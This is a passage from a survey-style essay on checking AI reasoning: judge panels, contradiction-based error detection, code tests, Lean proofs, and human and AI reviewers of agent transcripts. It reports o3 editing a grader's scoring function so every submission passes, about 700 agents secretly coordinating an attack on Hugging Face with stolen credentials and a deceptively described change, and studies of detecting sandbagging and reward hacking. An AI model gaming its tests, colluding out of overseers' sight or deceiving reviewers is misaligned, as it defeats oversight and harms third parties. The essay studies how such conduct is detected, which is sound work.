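expected overrating of the chosen solution ≤ s × √(2 × ln K),

where K is the number of solutions and s is, roughly, the typical size of the panel's error. The limit is 1.2 times s for two solutions and 2.6 times s for 32.

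The practical results so far are modest. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems, written by a tiny model that was usually wrong. The highest-scoring solution was correct on 7.5% of problems with the best single judge, 10.0% with a plain average of the judges and 10.8% with weights based on covariance. The last two differ by one problem, and picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 36.7%. They did not compare these panels with panels whose judges were chosen according to developer. The 9-point gain on search relevance that Balasubramanian and colleagues got from their couplings is still better evidence that measuring dependence can help, though their method has trouble with errors that nearly all the judges share.

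A panel's votes can also determine when to bring in a stronger check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that calls Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, only when five models split 3–2. This limits calls to Z3 to cases where one more vote could change the outcome. But the system never checks errors shared by four or all five models, and widely shared errors are common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses shared errors by measuring how often judges miss the same deliberately corrupted facts and sending their riskiest acceptances to a check against outside evidence.

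### Contradictions as evidence

Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody has the right answers. Take two claims about the numbers 61 and 72, one that 61 is the smaller and one that it is the larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and this would be clear even to someone who could not compare the numbers. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor:

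share of pairs where both models accept both claims ≤ share of false claims that both models accept.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Those verdicts are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower limit that unlabelled verdicts can give without further assumptions.

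The floor catches more shared errors when the models contradict themselves more often. In the plain yes-or-no answers of 15 open models, it caught 71–98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from a tendency to say yes, and correcting for this lowered the range to 30–78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair were more consistent, and the floor caught only 5–39% of their shared errors on three of the four datasets.

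The test is therefore weakest on the models people would most like to use as checkers. Two models that have both learned to multiply the late rates of two buses will both accept "both are late on 2% of days" and reject the opposite. If the floor falls, the two models may share fewer errors, or they may only have become more consistent about them.

With some labelled claims, a classifier can also rank the claims that both models accept by how suspicious they are. Gorbett and colleagues trained one on the models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct verdict 82% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Reading one model's activity worked as well as reading both, and an ordinary probe for truth did better than either. The improvement came from reading each model more accurately rather than from comparing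 the two.

### Running the code

Running a program tests a solver's work without relying on any model's opinion of it. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available.

A failed test is strong evidence of an error if the expected output is right, but a passed test is evidence only about the inputs it used. For example, the tree-building program that a judge accepted without a critic's help passed on its sample inputs but failed on a tree with three nodes. Choosing the inputs also reintroduces shared error, because a model that misreads a task when it writes the program may misread it the same way when it writes the tests, and the program will then pass.

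The solver must also be unable to alter the test. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 a programming-contest problem. The model found that its code shared a library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its chain of thought included a prediction that it would score 100%.

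### What Lean guarantees

A proof can cover every input, while a test covers only some. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in a formal language. Someone writes the definitions and the claim in that language, and a person or a model then writes the proof. A small core program checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved, so a persuasive style doesn't affect the result. The draft on the Manin constant that passed twelve reviews by models could not have passed Lean, because it relied on a false claim about power series.

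On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Experts usually need far longer than a day to check a proof of that importance by reading it.

Formalising research proofs used to take a great deal of human labour. Ju and colleagues built an agent called Archon to do this and paired it with their informal solver, Rethlas. After Rethlas settled a 2014 question in commutative algebra, Archon translated the proof into Lean with essentially no human help and filled in real gaps in the argument. It could draw on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 267,000 proved theorems. On another research problem, Archon needed a one-sentence hint.

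Lean guarantees that the formal claim follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that it matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 96 − 100 is 0. If a question said that the baker had sold 100 of the 96 rolls, a careless formal version could lead to a valid proof that each shop gets 0 rolls, when the right response is that the figures are impossible. Contradictory assumptions in a formal claim are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

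Ju and colleagues write that someone must still check that the top-level statement and its definitions capture the intended mathematics. For example, someone who knows the field has to read the Lean statement and confirm that it expresses the 1991 local smoothing conjecture. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, though the definitions may be long. Using a model for this check would bring back the risk of a shared misreading.

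Most everyday reasoning cannot be checked with Lean in this way. Lean would accept a proof that two buses are both late on 2% of days if one is late on 10%, the other on 20%, and the delays are independent. But it cannot check whether the delays really are independent, and they might not be, since snow could delay both buses.

### Teaching a PRM with a proof tool's verdicts

Proof tools can still help check ordinary reasoning by labelling a PRM's training data. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes a 2025 method of this kind called FOVER. A model writes solutions to formal problems, then Z3 marks each step of the logic tasks as right or wrong, and the proof assistant Isabelle does the same for proofs. A PRM trained on these labels can then score steps written in ordinary language. According to *VeriBound*'s summary, such PRMs became better at checking competition mathematics,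 general exam questions and everyday inference, although none of the training labels came from those tasks.

Z3 and Isabelle account for everything in the formal problem, so unlike a model that labels steps, they don't pass blind spots on to the PRM. The finished PRM still has the gaps of its base model, however, because formal logic can teach it that a conclusion needs its premises but can't teach it everyday facts, such as that snow delays buses.

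It is also unclear why the training carries over, or how far. Rahman and Alsharari give an upper bound on the PRM's error on new tasks, but the bound includes the statistical distance between the training steps and the new ones. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two kinds of text never overlap, and formal logic and prose almost never do. Since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound rules out almost nothing for transfer between them.

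### People, with and without help

People learn from different sources than models do, so they should make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. They recruited 416 people online and used the most common answer among three people as a committee's verdict.

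Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have reached 78.0%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. The people therefore added more new information than a second model did, even though they were not experts.

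The researchers then gave people help from a model. In one version, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but committees did much worse on the questions that Sonnet alone gets wrong, which number 347 out of 1,000. Unaided committees answered about 127 of these correctly (36.7%), and committees with help only about 71 (20.6%). Committees with help made up most of this loss on questions that Sonnet had got right. In a second version, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini gets wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

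This trade-off is bad for anyone using people to check a model, because the people became more accurate mainly where the model was already right. Listing alternative answers did not prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, people who chose from a list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right.

The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On two of the eight datasets, the model that set the standard could also search the web, while the assistant could not. But the drop of about 15 points appeared with both models and both kinds of help.

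Combining the answers afterwards did not recover the lost benefit. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for deciding when to trust the person and when to trust the model, mostly by comparing confidence. On average, the best rule in each set-up did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone. They suggest instead asking for the person's own judgment before showing any advice, or giving people evidence without the model's verdict. They cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

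A model's criticisms, like its answers, can sway the people who check them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five in-house reviewers of AI-generated video adverts accepted 75% of a model's findings about the product shown. Only 46% of those findings were right, according to labels from people who had not seen the model's output. One reviewer watched the same adverts with and without the findings, and marked the product as wrong in 50–61% of scenes with them and 12–25% without them. Some of the extra faults may be real, because that reviewer sped up over time when working without the findings and probably missed some faults.

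People also miss errors when no model is advising them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people oversee a programming agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Many missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defects, and others misread evidence of them. A person adds independence only by doing something that could expose the error, such as running the program on an awkward input.

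### Readers that the investigators did not trust

Sometimes there is too much material for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

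The investigators had good reason to distrust these readers, because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators checked the readers' work against the originals by hand where they could, rewrote the instructions when the results were poor, and sometimes had a second reader review the first one's work. They found serious mistakes, some of them late. One reader had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Since the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, METR expects other errors remain.

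The second reader did not always help. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The first reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either reader was lying, but is not confident it would have noticed a lie. Both readers tended to excuse the agent, and the fault became clear only when people examined the case themselves.

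A more systematic way to test such readers is to give them transcripts that people have already labelled. Hall and Thompson did this with an earlier METR collection and several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When set to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best readers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance to hide an ability). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because METR had told a model to do badly and then removed the instruction from its reasoning.

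Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A reader with these error rates would flag 800 of them, together with 4,950 innocent ones, and would miss 200. Hall and Thompson conclude that such readers are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged transcripts for the reader's known error rates:

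share with sandbagging = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

Here the reader flags 5.75% of the transcripts, which corresponds to the correct sandbagging rate of 1%. But if its true false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 5.75% would correspond to a sandbagging rate of only about 0.3%. People therefore need to label a sample of the new transcripts without seeing the reader's verdicts.
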